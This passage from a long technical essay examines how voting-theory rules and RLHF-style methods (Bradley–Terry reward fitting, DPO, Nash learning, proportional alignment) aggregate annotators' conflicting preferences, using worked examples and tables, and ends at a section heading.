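Even when the lottery does use several arms, the shares need not match the sizes of the groups. Suppose 45 percent of users have the ranking A-B-C, 30 percent have B-C-A and 25 percent have C-A-B. The majorities form a cycle with margins of 40 points for A over B, 50 for B over C and 10 for C over A. The resulting lottery is:

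| Arm | Users who rank it first | Probability in the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 10% |
| C | 25% | 40% |

The smallest group hears its favourite four times as often as the group that prefers B hears B. A group whose favourite loses to every arm in the cycle would never hear it. In the office, each listener gets their favourite a third of the time only because the three rankings are symmetrical.

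Defenders of maximal lotteries can reply that the rule was not meant to be proportional. Brandl and colleagues argue that chance should play a part only when there is no clear winner, which they, like Condorcet, take to mean that no arm beats all the others. Random dictatorship uses chance in almost every election, and it gives some probability to any arm that someone ranks first, even if everyone else hates it. Brandl and colleagues also cite a 1977 comparison by Fishburn and Gehrlein, in which majority rule between two options satisfied voters better on average than a proportional lottery did.

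Another defence of maximal lotteries concerns average utility. Halpern and colleagues describe a model in which users choose more consistently when the difference in utility between two arms is larger. A parameter η sets the strength of this effect. When η is large, the best arm's average utility can, in the worst case, be at least about η times the Borda winner's. A maximal lottery limits this ratio to about η/2, and no rule that gets one comparison from each user can guarantee better. However, average utility can be high even when a minority of users gets nothing.

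There is also little to gain on average from denying the minority a share when the groups are almost equal. If A has 51 percent support, always playing A gives 51 percent of users their favourite on any given day, while the proportional lottery does so for 50.02 percent on average, about one percentage point fewer. With 90 percent support for A, the figures are 90 and 82 percent, and the eight-point difference makes the case for majority rule stronger.

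Brandl and colleagues suggest using maximal lotteries for repeated decisions, such as where coworkers have lunch or which song a radio station plays next, and note that the probabilities can also be read as shares of time or money. Repetition makes a lottery easier to accept when preferences form a cycle, because everyone can see each option get a turn. Repetition doesn't help the 49 percent, because A gets all of the time.

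The rule can't make an exception for them because it uses only the population matrix, which would be the same if every user were almost indifferent. Random dictatorship can divide the time in proportion to support only because it uses individual users' favourites.

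## What happens when one score is fitted to everyone's comparisons

The most common way of training a language model on people's comparisons gives each arm a single score, the same for every user, and treats the arm with the highest score as the best, without an explicit voting rule. As before, the arms are candidate responses to a prompt and the users are annotators.

### The Bradley–Terry model

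The Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, gives each arm i a score r(i) and assumes that

P(i,j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(i) − r(j)))).

One arm's lead in score over another is the logarithm of its odds of winning. Arms with equal scores each win half the time, a lead of 1 corresponds to a win probability of 0.73, and a lead of 3 corresponds to 0.95.

Fitting the model finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability, under those scores, of the annotator's actual choice. The penalty is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and 2.3 if it was 0.1. Everyone's comparisons go into the same sum, so the fitted scores don't depend on who made which choice.

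For the office with all four playlists, the best fit gives D a score of log 2, or about 0.69, and gives A, B and C a score of 0. These scores correctly predict that D beats each of the others with probability 0.67, but they predict a probability of 0.5 for every comparison in the cycle among A, B and C. No scores can reproduce that cycle, because the differences A − B, B − C and C − A always add up to zero. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives the example of a cycle in which each arm beats the next with probability 2/3. To fit it, each arm's score would have to be log 2 higher than the next, so the differences would add up to 3 log 2 instead of zero.

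The Bradley–Terry model can also misfit preferences that have no cycle. User 1 prefers A to D with odds of 1.5 to 1 and D to B with odds of 4 to 1. Under the model, User 1 would then prefer A to B with odds of 6 to 1, a probability of 0.86, but the actual probability is 0.8.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard training method, uses these scores in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a number, to the pooled comparisons. They then train the original language model to write responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

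new probability ∝ original probability × e^(r/λ).

If 51 percent of annotators prefer A and 49 percent prefer B, A's fitted score is only 0.04 higher than B's. With λ at 0.1 and a model that originally gave both responses equally often, A's share rises to 60 percent. As λ approaches zero, A's share approaches 100 percent. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, gives the same result in the ideal case.

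### When scores can respect every majority

A weaker requirement is that in every pair, the arm a majority prefers has the higher score, whatever the exact probabilities. Liu and colleagues proved that if no pair is tied, such scores exist if and only if the population has no majority cycle.

If the comparisons form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, no scores can match them, because r(A) would have to exceed r(B), r(B) exceed r(C), and r(C) exceed r(A). If there is no cycle, we can start with any arm and keep moving to an arm that beats the current one. We never return to an earlier arm, so we must stop at an arm that nothing beats. Since there are no ties, that arm is the Condorcet winner. We give it the highest score, remove it, and repeat with the remaining arms, giving each new winner the next highest score. Every arm then scores higher than all the arms it beats.

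If there are ties, the same steps still produce scores that respect every majority, but tied arms can't always have equal scores. For example, if A beats C and both tie with B, giving tied arms equal scores would also give A and C the same score.

The theorem establishes when suitable scores exist, but not whether fitting will find them. In the office with D, no scores agree with every majority, yet the Bradley–Terry fit puts the Condorcet winner first. In other cases, suitable scores exist but the fit doesn't find them.

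### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda ranking

In the earlier population, 60 percent of users rank the options A-B-C and 40 percent rank them B-C-A. The majority preferences have no cycle, and scores of 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C would respect all of them. But if all pairs are equally common in the data, the Bradley–Terry fit gives A a score of 0, B 0.31 and C −1.24. The fit therefore ranks B first and predicts that A beats B with probability 0.42, although the true probability is 0.6. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) presents the same population as five people choosing a colour, where red gets the top score although three of the five like blue best.

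The fit puts B first because B is the Borda winner, the arm with the highest average win probability. At the best fit, raising or lowering any one score slightly must not reduce the total penalty. For arm i, this means that

sum over j of [predicted P(i,j) − actual P(i,j)] = 0,

so each arm's average predicted win probability equals its actual average. B's predicted probabilities are 0.58 against A and 0.82 against C, which average 0.7, as do the actual values of 0.4 and 1. An arm with a higher score has a higher predicted probability against every opponent, and therefore a higher average. The scores must then rank the arms by their actual averages, which are their Borda scores.

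Siththaranjan and colleagues stated this result for language models, but Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response. A real reward model computes scores from features of the text, so adjusting one score changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proves that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fit can rank a response that every annotator prefers below the alternative.

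### How the choice of pairs changes the winner

The Borda result also depends on which responses annotators see. If developers pair responses at random but draw some more often than others, the fit follows a weighted Borda score in which opponents drawn more often count for more. In the 60–40 example, A comes first if C makes up less than a fifth of the draws. If C makes up more, B comes first because it does better against C.

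As with cloned arms, a language model that writes many versions of C can therefore change which response gets the top score. Halpern and colleagues describe a proposal by Procaccia and colleagues to give less weight to responses that have many close neighbours in the sample, though someone still has to decide what counts as close.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* partly defends the standard method. The trained model can be nearly as useful on average as the best possible model if the sampled responses match what the model produced before this training. Otherwise, some loss is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

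Leaving out a pair altogether has a larger effect. Pásztor and colleagues consider three groups of annotators, with rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. If each group is smaller than half the population, the majorities form a cycle. The fitted ranking then depends on which pair is missing:

| Missing pair | Majorities in the data | Fitted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | A beats B, B beats C | A-B-C |
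| A and B | B beats C, C beats A | B-C-A |
| B and C | C beats A, A beats B | C-A-B |

Each fitted ranking matches one group's ranking, so leaving out a pair amounts to choosing whose ranking counts. If the groups are equal in size and A is never compared with C, the scores fit the other two pairs perfectly, so the data don't show the problem. The scores predict that A beats C with probability 0.8, but only a third of annotators prefer A to C.

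If all three pairs are compared equally often and the groups are the same size, the scores are equal and training doesn't change the model's probabilities. If the groups instead make up 45, 30 and 25 percent of annotators, A has the highest Borda score. As the penalty approaches zero, the model's probability of answering A approaches 1, although 55 percent of annotators prefer C to A.

### One label per pair

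Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that the conflict with Condorcet's criterion largely disappears under the common labelling practice of having exactly one annotator compare each pair of responses to a prompt. Different annotators can label different pairs, and the labels may contain cycles.

Each entry in the table of labels is then 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score is its share of wins. A response that wins all its comparisons has the highest possible share, and the fit ranks it first. (Strictly, its best score is infinite, because raising the score always improves the fit.) Xiao and colleagues conclude that under this condition reward fitting always selects the Condorcet winner when one exists.

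However, that winner is the Condorcet winner of the collected labels, which may not be the population's. Suppose a different annotator from the 60–40 population labels each of the three pairs. A wins both its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and B wins both of its with probability 0.4. The labels form a cycle the remaining 24 percent of the time. So A, the population's Condorcet winner, is less likely than B to be the Condorcet winner of the labels. If one annotator ranks all the responses to a prompt, the Condorcet winner of the labels is that person's favourite. Xiao and colleagues quote a project that asked annotators to rank between four and nine responses at a time.

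Their second proposal avoids this problem but needs several annotators for every pair. Developers replace the annotators' answers with the majority label before fitting the scores. The scores follow the Copeland rule, which counts majority wins, and A comes first in the 60–40 example. Halpern and colleagues report that developers of many prominent projects already use majority labels because they regard the minority's answers as noise. The drawback, as with the Copeland rule generally, is that a narrow majority counts as much as a wide one.

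### Nash learning from human feedback

In 2024, Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced Nash learning from human feedback. Instead of giving each response a score, it fits a model that estimates the probability that people prefer one response to another. Such a model can represent a cycle. The language model is then trained in a game against an opponent that also writes responses, to find the strategy with the best worst-case chance of being preferred. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the solution for each prompt is the von Neumann winner, the lottery over responses that no single response beats more than half the time.

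Liu and colleagues proved that if there are no ties, this solution uses a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. Otherwise it mixes at least three responses. It can't mix just two, because one would beat the other, and always choosing the better one would beat the mixture.

The mixture never includes a response from outside the top group, the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. It may leave out some members of that group. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in a cycle, where every majority is two thirds. The mixture uses three of them a third of the time each and never uses the fourth, even though the fourth beats one of the others.

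In practice, training includes a penalty, so the solution gives some probability to every response the original model could produce. In the 51–49 split, if both responses are equally common at the start, the majority's response gets 78 percent of the output at the penalty strength of 0.008 that Munos and colleagues used for their reported results. With a 60–40 split, it gets nearly all of the output. The minority's share is a side effect of the penalty and a poor measure of the minority's support.

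Pásztor and colleagues replace the simultaneous game with one in which a leader answers first and a follower, who sees that answer, tries to improve on it. With groups of 45, 30 and 25 percent, the leader chooses A because only 55 percent of users would prefer the follower's best reply, compared with 70 percent if the leader chose B and 75 percent if it chose C. The follower replaces A with C, C with B, and B with A, so a user who keeps asking for another answer sees all three within three tries. Three independent draws, with each answer equally likely, would include the user's favourite only 70 percent of the time.

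### When more support lowers a response's probability

Under the von Neumann winner, an arm can lose probability by becoming more popular, as A did earlier when it improved against B. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero prove in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026) that Nash learning avoids this only with a strong enough penalty. The strength must be at least 1/8 if every annotator supplies a ranking, and at least 3/8 for arbitrary preferences. Munos and colleagues tried values between 0.005 and 0.02. DPO avoids the problem at any penalty strength.

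Under both DPO and Nash learning, a response's probability can fall when a new annotator joins and ranks it first. In DPO, this happens because the new annotator also ranks the other responses, which can raise a rival's fitted score by more than the favourite's. This defect can't occur when probabilities depend directly on Borda scores, so the common description of DPO as a form of Borda voting is only partly right.

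The two methods also differ when developers train on one batch of preferences and then another. The order of the batches doesn't affect the ideal result with DPO, but it can with Nash learning, because there the value of a response depends on the responses it is compared with, and training on the first batch changes those.

### Output in proportion to support

None of these methods is designed to give each group a share of the output that matches its size. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, call this goal population-proportional alignment. To measure it, they group people by their favourite option, divide each group's share of the output by its share of the population, and take the lowest result. A value of 1 means every group gets its exact share, and 0 means some group's favourite never appears.

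Their method uses only the population matrix. Everyone who ranks an arm first also prefers it to each rival, so the group that ranks it first can be no larger than the arm's lowest win probability. The method gives each arm a probability proportional to this limit. For the 51–49 split, the limits are 0.51 and 0.49, so each group's favorite arm gets a probability equal to the group's share. For the cycle with groups of 45, 30 and 25 percent, the limits also equal the group sizes, whereas the von Neumann winner gives the second group's favorite only 10 percent.

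The result is less exact when one option is a compromise that nobody ranks first. In the office with D, the limits are 2/3 for D and 1/3 for each of the others, so D gets 40 percent of the time and A, B and C get 20 percent each. Each listener's favourite gets only 60 percent of its proportional share.

Some inaccuracy is unavoidable, because different populations can have the same matrix. If every pair of M arms is tied, any arm could be the favourite of half the users, while the other half hold the reverse ranking. Any method must give at least one arm a probability of 1/M or less, so a method that uses only the matrix cannot guarantee a value above 2/M. The method also relies on users having fixed rankings, since a population of nearly indifferent users could produce the same matrix.

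A method with proportional output cannot always choose the Condorcet winner, as the 51–49 split shows. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that gradually shifts the output towards the arm with the highest limit. That arm is the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

### Measurements on real preferences and trained models

Holliday and colleagues calculated these ideal solutions for OpenAI's CoVal data set to see how often the problems arise with real preferences. The data set has 1,399 sets of rankings, each covering four responses, with about 17 annotators per set on average. They looked at cases where changing or removing one annotator's ranking would shift a response's probability by at least one percentage point. Among these, moving a response up someone's ranking lowered its probability in about 5 percent of cases for Nash learning with a penalty of 0.01, and in none with a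 penalty of 0.1. Adding an annotator had the wrong effect in up to 18 percent of cases for Nash learning and up to 22 percent for DPO.

The order of training had a larger effect. Splitting the annotators into two batches and swapping the order of the batches changed the result of Nash learning for at least 18 to 21 percent of all the sets, depending on the language model. In the median case, at least 35 percent of the probability moved to different responses.

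Holliday and colleagues then trained real language models on some of these preferences. DPO matched the calculations closely and reproduced nearly all the predicted wrong-way effects. Nash learning matched the calculations less reliably. In some cases, annotators strongly supported a response that the original model almost never wrote. In theory, training should have made this response almost certain, but it favoured one that had been more common at the start. This is probably because a model learning from its own output rarely produces the better response.

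Kim and colleagues first tested their proportional method without a language model, using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard reward fitting chose films that beat a random film 78 percent of the time, and Nash learning 77 percent, but both scored 0 for proportionality. The proportional method scored 0.49 but beat a random film only 60 percent of the time.

With a trained language model, the results depended on the task. For made-up questions about favourite colours, with 1,000 simulated annotators, DPO beat the original model 86 percent of the time and scored 0 for proportionality, while the proportional method beat it 62 percent of the time and scored 0.09. On more realistic prompts testing style preferences, the win rates were 85 percent for DPO and 84 percent for the proportional method, and the proportionality scores were 0.38 and 0.50. Another AI model supplied the preferences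 and sorted the responses into groups, so these figures are only rough. They do show that a trained model can keep serving a minority that the unpenalised ideal would leave out.

Pásztor and colleagues compared the methods on a small language model with 0.5 billion parameters. The Nash-trained version beat the one trained on scores in 61 percent of comparisons. The leader's first answers did about as well as the Nash-trained version's, and the follower's revisions beat the Nash-trained version's answers 59 percent of the time. A model of human preferences judged the comparisons, so people might judge differently.

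Beyond some point, distinguishing responses in more detail can also make a reward model less accurate. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's error into two parts. One part comes from treating different responses as the same, and it shrinks as the model uses more features of the text. The other comes from preferences that no scores can fit, and it tends to grow because distinguishing more responses reveals more cycles. In tests on three sets of real preferences, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

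## Judging an arm against each user's own favourite

Most of the methods so far use only the population matrix, which doesn't record who preferred what. Ahmed and Ghasemi keep the users' matrices separate and score each arm for each user against that user's own Condorcet winner. Duels produce no ratings, so measuring how well an arm serves a particular user requires something to compare it with, and the user's favourite is an obvious candidate.

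### The user score

If w_d is user d's Condorcet winner, the user score of arm i is

s_d(i) = 2 × P_d(i, w_d).

The favourite beats itself with probability 0.5 by convention, so doubling the probability gives it a score of 1. Every other arm loses to the favourite more than half the time, so it scores less than 1. An arm that never beats the favourite scores 0. A score of 0.8 means the user picks the arm over their favourite 40 percent of the time.

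For a single user, the score is regret on a different scale. An arm's shortfall against the favourite equals (1 − s_d(i))/2, so for user 1, D has a shortfall of 0.1 and a score of 0.8. The two measures come apart when there are several users, because the usual regret then compares everyone's outcome with the same arm. For the office with all four playlists, that arm is D:

| | Score for user 1 | Score for user 2 | Score for user 3 | Shortfall against D in the population | Average win rate |
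|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| **B** | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| **C** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| **D** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.67 |

D is the best playlist by both population measures, and the users' scores support that choice. Replacing D with A would raise user 1's score by 0.2 but lower the other two users' scores by 0.6 and 0.4. The shortfall is 0.17 for each of A, B and C, so unlike the scores it doesn't show which users would be worse off.

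### A population where the verdicts differ

Suppose the three listeners keep their rankings but now always pick the playlist they rank higher. D still beats each rival with probability 0.67, so it is still the population's Condorcet winner, and the last two columns of the table stay the same. But D is everyone's second choice, so nobody ever picks it over their favourite. Its score drops from 0.8 to 0 for every user, which makes it the worst arm on the list. A now scores 1 for user 1 and 0 for the others. By this measure, A is better than D for user 1 and as good as D for users 2 and 3, even though users 2 and 3 always choose D over A.

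When users' preferences are perfectly consistent, an arm scores 1 if it is the user's first choice and 0 otherwise. Chen and Frazier use a similar all-or-nothing measure, a version of weak regret that adds 1 for every round in which the favourite is not on offer. This suits their food-delivery app because it serves one person at a time, so any other arm is only a temporary mistake. An office with one playlist and three different favourites will always give at least two people something else, so the differences between second, third and fourth choices matter a great deal.

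### What the score takes for granted

Ahmed and Ghasemi call the score "the fundamental unit of utility" for their objective. An argument for using it this way would run as follows:

1. Every user has a favourite among the arms on offer.
2. How well an arm serves a user depends only on how it compares with that favourite.
3. The more often a user picks an arm over the favourite, the less they lose by getting that arm instead.
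4. Equal scores stand for equal satisfaction, whoever the users are.

So a decision maker can treat the scores as the users' utilities. Ahmed and Ghasemi formally assume only that a favourite exists. The other three steps are implicit in using the score as a utility.

Most individuals probably have a favourite, though a group that the system treats as one user may not. Where a user has no favourite, Ahmed and Ghasemi suggest that Copeland or Borda scores might serve instead.

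A small change in one preference can also change a user's favourite, and with it the scores of other arms. Suppose user 1 preferred A to D with probability 0.51 instead of 0.6. C would still score 0.2, because it beats A 10 percent of the time. If the probability fell to 0.49, D would become the favourite and C's score would double to 0.4, because C beats D 20 percent of the time. User 1's opinion of C would be the same in both cases. Telling the two cases apart would take about 30,000 duels.

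### The comparisons it leaves out

With K arms, a user's matrix contains K(K−1)/2 separate probabilities, and the score uses only the K−1 that involve the favourite. For ten arms, that is 9 out of 45.

Scoring arms only against a user's favourite can rank two arms in the opposite order to the user's own preference. Suppose a listener prefers their favourite to playlist X with probability 0.6 and to playlist Y with probability 0.7, but prefers Y to X with probability 0.6. X scores 0.8 and Y scores 0.6. If everyone in the office had these preferences, X would score higher for every listener, even though every listener would lean towards Y.

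Strong stochastic transitivity rules this out. If a user prefers Y to X, the favourite must beat X at least as often as it beats Y, so X can't have the higher score. The listener in the example satisfies only the weak version. Ahmed and Ghasemi assume neither version. For their simulated users, they draw the win probabilities between non-favourites at random, regardless of how those arms do against the favourite, so a simulated user prefers the lower-scoring of two such arms about half the time. Real users' preferences are likely to match the scores more often, but the scores alone would not identify a user whose preferences don't.

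### Strength or consistency

Whether a win probability measures how much a user cares depends on why people waver. In a common model, users compare the utilities of two arms but make random errors. If g is how much more utility a user gets from the favourite than from arm i, and σ is the size of the errors, the Bradley–Terry formula gives

s_d(i) = 2 / (1 + e^(g/σ)).

For one user whose errors stay the same size, a larger loss means a lower score, so the scores rank the arms correctly, but comparing scores between users can be misleading. Suppose three listeners all lose the same amount of utility when they hear D instead of their favourite. If one of them gives D a score of 0.8, a listener who makes errors half as large gives it 0.62, and one who makes errors twice as large gives it 0.90. More duels would not separate the size of the loss, g, from the size of the errors, σ, because the choice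 probabilities depend only on the ratio g/σ.

The problem is worst at the bottom of the scale. A playlist that a listener always turns down scores 0, whether they like it slightly less than their favourite or can't stand it. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, retell an example by Pearce that shows how large a difference the score can miss. Someone must choose between two options for five kindergarten children. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each, and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each, and the fifth is cured. If the four always prefer more toys, y scores 0 for each of them, the same as x scores for the child who dies.

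In one of Ahmed and Ghasemi's own tests, the scores measure agreement within a group, rather than strength of preference or one person's consistency. The test used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. If each person had been a user, every score would have been 0 or 1. Instead, Ahmed and Ghasemi grouped people with similar rankings into five or ten clusters, treated each cluster as a user, and set P_d(i,j) to the share of its members who rank i above j. They also moved every probability between 0.4 and 0.6 to the nearer of those two values, so only the cluster's favourite can score above 0.8. A score of 0.8 means that about 40 percent or more of the members prefer that sushi to the cluster's favourite. A cluster with a high score may still contain many people who dislike what they get.

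### When the list changes

If the office removes playlist A, users 2 and 3 keep their favourites, but user 1's favourite becomes D. User 1's scores then have a new reference point:

| | User 1, before | User 1, after | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| **C** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| **D** | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Before the change, B and C had the same three scores in a different order, so any rule that treats users alike had to rank them equally. Afterwards, C ranks above B, although nobody has changed their mind about B or C and the population still prefers B to C with probability 0.57.

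Adding an arm changes the scores only if it becomes somebody's favourite. This is an advantage over the Borda rule, where a slightly worse copy of an existing arm can change the winner. But a new favourite can have a large effect. If the office added a playlist that user 1 always picked over the other four, then A, B, C and D would all score 0 for user 1, and the scores would no longer reflect that user's preferences among them.

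Peitler and Schlag separate two requirements that Arrow's theorem combines. The first is that preferences about unlisted options shouldn't affect the evaluation of listed ones. The second, menu independence, is that removing an option from the list shouldn't change how the remaining ones compare. The user score meets the first requirement but violates the second. If the office instead measured every playlist against each user's favourite in the whole music catalogue, available or not, the score would meet the second but violate the first. Removing A for the day would leave D at 0.8 and C at 0.2, but those scores would depend on user 1's opinion of a playlist that the office can't play.

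Menu dependence is not always a mistake. Peitler and Schlag cite Amartya Sen's example of a guest who leaves the last apple in the basket but would take one if there were two. The second apple changes the guest's choice because taking one no longer empties the basket. Removing A, by contrast, does not change what it is like to listen to C.

A better defence treats the score as a measure of how much a user has to complain about. User 1 can reasonably object to hearing C when A is available, but has less reason to object when it isn't. Peitler and Schlag accept a similar argument for bargaining, where they think a fair share depends on what the parties could achieve. For policymakers, who make one decision after another, they recommend a fixed reference because it keeps those decisions consistent. An office whose list changes every week seems closer to the policymakers' situation.

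### Reference points in bargaining

Economists faced the problem of reference points long before dueling bandits existed. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considers two people who can both gain from a deal and sets each person's utility to zero at the outcome without cooperation, now called the disagreement point. His solution is the deal with the largest product of gains. In his example, Bill and Jack swap goods such as a book, a pen and a knife, and the best swap gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5. These two gains can't be compared, because Nash leaves the units of each person's utility open. Multiplying all of Jack's numbers by 100 would lead to the same swap.

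Ahmed and Ghasemi also multiply users' utilities, so the units don't matter for them either, and the factor of 2 in the score is only a convenience. But the zero point does matter. Nash's zero is the outcome if talks failed, which in the office might be silence. A user score of 0 doesn't correspond to a fallback outcome like this. A playlist can score 0 and still be much better than silence, and a listener who can't work while music is playing still gives a score of 1 to the playlist they mind least.

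Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, use each person's best possible result as a second reference point, alongside the disagreement point. If the disagreement point is scored 0 and the best possible result 1, their solution gives both people the same score, as high as possible. The user score also sets the favourite to 1, but it has no disagreement point. *The Kalai-Smorodinski solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization* (2019) notes that the solution depends strongly on this point, so the choice of one would matter.

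A third approach, relative utilitarianism, also puts each person's utility on a scale from 0 to 1 but picks the option with the highest sum. Peitler and Schlag compare the three on a problem that amounts to dividing a resource. If person 2's share is a, person 1's utility is 1 − a and person 2's is a^(2/5), with 0 for both if they fail to agree. The second column below gives the results. The third shows what happens if person 2 can take at most half, which rules out only divisions that none of the three methods would have chosen:

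| Method | Person 2's share | Person 2's share with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Smorodinsky | 35% | 25% |
| Nash | 29% | 29% |
| Relative utilitarianism | 22% | 34% |

Nash's result stays the same because he assumes that removing unchosen deals makes no difference. The other two methods change in opposite directions. The cap lowers person 2's ideal, so any given share becomes a larger fraction of it. Kalai and Smorodinsky's method therefore treats person 2 as better off and gives them less. Maximising the sum of the fractions gives person 2 more, because each extra unit they receive now adds more to the total. Removing a user's favourite playlist scales up some of their scores in the same way, and whether this helps or harms them depends on how the decision maker combines the scores.

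Peitler (2024) points out in *Rational Bargaining* that Nash's independence assumption is incompatible with the requirements that lead to summing normalised utilities, so anyone who prefers the sum has to accept that unchosen options can affect which option is chosen.

### Relative utilitarianism and comparisons between people

In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) make the best-known case for relative utilitarianism as a general rule for social choice. They set each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1, and show that adding up these utilities is the only method that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's conditions. They mainly give up the requirement that the strength of people's preferences make no difference.

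Their utilities come from choices between lotteries. If D has a utility of 0.8 for user 1, then user 1 is indifferent between D and a lottery with an 80 percent chance of A, the best playlist, and a 20 percent chance of C, the worst. A user score of 0.8 instead comes from how often user 1 picks D over A. In the kindergarten example, if dying is the worst possible outcome for each child, 1,000 toys have a lottery utility of almost 1, and y is clearly better than x. This works only if the scale covers all conceivable outcomes, including the deaths of the other four children. On a scale made from x and y alone, every child gives 1 to one option and 0 to the other, so adding the utilities amounts to a majority vote, which x wins.

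Normalising can reverse ordinary decisions too. In another of Peitler and Schlag's examples, a monopolist either charges students $20 and adults $35 or charges everyone $30. The single price raises consumers' total benefit from $71,250 to $82,500. But if utilities are scaled so that each group's benefit at a price of zero is 1, the single price lowers students' utility from 0.25 to 0.06 and raises adults' only from 0.25 to 0.33. With equally many students and adults, the sum of utilities is therefore higher under separate prices. It would be higher under the single price if fewer than about 29 percent of the customers were students.

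When the worst option is set to 0, the normalised sum can change if someone adds or deletes an option that is worse than another for everyone. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) credits Arrow with observing this in 1951. Such an option can be a user's worst outcome but never a user's favourite, so adding or deleting it doesn't change the user scores.

The harder question is whether a given number means the same thing for different people. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) review the debate in *Fair Utilitarianism*. Critics of the 0–1 scale, including Arrow, Sen, and Luce and Raiffa, object that people's best options need not be equally good for them. If a rich person and a poor person each gamble for one dollar, winning counts as 1 for both. Defenders such as Isbell and Segal reply that the scale is meant to express a principle of fairness, not to describe feelings. Under that principle, everyone's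 best option should count equally, and so should everyone's worst.

This reply can justify giving every user's favourite a 1, but not treating one user's 0.8 as equal to another's, because the score doesn't fix the bottom of the scale. Suppose an easy-going listener picks their favourite over any other playlist 55 percent of the time, while a fussy one always picks it. Losing the favourite lowers the first listener's score by 0.1 and the second's by 1. If the office adds up the scores, the fussy listener has ten times as much influence. Whether that is fair depends on why the first listener wavers, as with the choice between averages and head counts. Adding up the scores also gives people who know how the system works a reason to vote for their favourite every time.

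The assumption that equal scores mean equal satisfaction is closer to a proposal Francis Edgeworth made in 1881, which Fleurbaey and Zuber list as a rival to the 0–1 scale. Edgeworth treated the smallest difference a person can notice as having the same value for everyone. Psychologists usually define that difference by how reliably people pick the better of two things, so two users who give an arm the same score are about the same number of noticeable steps from their favourites. The proposal has the weakness that the noise model revealed, because a listener with a keen ear notices more steps between the same two playlists and so appears to lose more when the office plays the wrong one.

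A learner could better estimate strength of preference by asking users to compare lotteries, for instance D every day against A on four days out of five and C on the fifth. This would take many more duels, and the answers would also reflect how users feel about risk. Fleurbaey and Zuber object that on a 0–1 scale, a more risk-averse person seems better off at every level between the worst and the best, although we would normally regard risk aversion as a burden. They instead propose matching people's utilities, and the value of a little extra income, at the poverty line. That reference point is the same for everyone and doesn't depend on the options available, but playlists have no obvious equivalent.

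## Combining users' scores and learning them from comparisons

User scores give the office three numbers for each playlist, one per listener. To choose a playlist, or a lottery over playlists, it has to combine them. It could add the scores up, look only at the lowest, or multiply them. Economists call the product Nash social welfare, after Nash's bargaining solution, and Ahmed and Ghasemi use it as their objective. Under a lottery, they take each user's utility to be the expected score:

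| | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B or C alone | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Even lottery over A, B and C | 1.6 | 0.53 | 0.152 |
| D alone | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.512 |

If D is not available, the even lottery and playing A every day have the same sum. The minimum and the product are both highest for the even lottery, since three numbers with a fixed total have the largest product when they are equal. If D is available, D alone scores best by all three methods. Playing A instead of D a tenth of the time would raise user 1's expected score to 0.82 but lower the others to 0.74 and 0.76, and the product would fall to 0.46.

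### Sum, minimum and product

The three methods can also give three different answers. Hossain, Micha and Shah (2021), in *Fair Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, describe ten people and two arms. Four people get 1 from the first arm and 0 from the second, and the other six get the reverse. The sum is highest if the second arm is always chosen, and the minimum is highest if each arm is chosen half the time. If the first arm is chosen with probability p, the product is p⁴(1 − p)⁶, which is highest at p = 0.4.

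Hossain and colleagues describe the product as a middle ground between the sum, which is unfair to minorities, and the minimum, which many consider too extreme. If one person disagrees with nine others, maximizing the minimum would split the time equally, while maximizing the product would give the one person a tenth of it. In the 51–49 population, maximizing the product gives the minority a 49 percent share, whereas the von Neumann winner gives it nothing.

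Maximizing the product also protects groups. Suppose m of the N users controlled m/N of the probability and got nothing the rest of the time. They could not all do better than under the lottery with the highest product, a property economists call the core. At that lottery, moving a little probability to any arm can't raise the product. So for any arm, if we divide each user's score by that user's current utility, the results add up to at most N. Because the group controls only m/N of the probability, its members' new utilities, divided by their old ones, add up to at most m. The average of these ratios is at most 1, so at least one member doesn't gain. For a single user, this guarantees an expected score of at least 1/N.

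However, the exact proportional split depends on the zeros in the example. If each group gave the other's arm a score of 0.8 instead of 0, the product would be highest when the majority's arm gets all the time. Moving a little time to the minority's arm would raise four people's utilities slightly and lower six people's by almost as much. With groups of four and six, the minority's arm gets some time only if each group scores the other's arm below two thirds.

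### Where the zero lies

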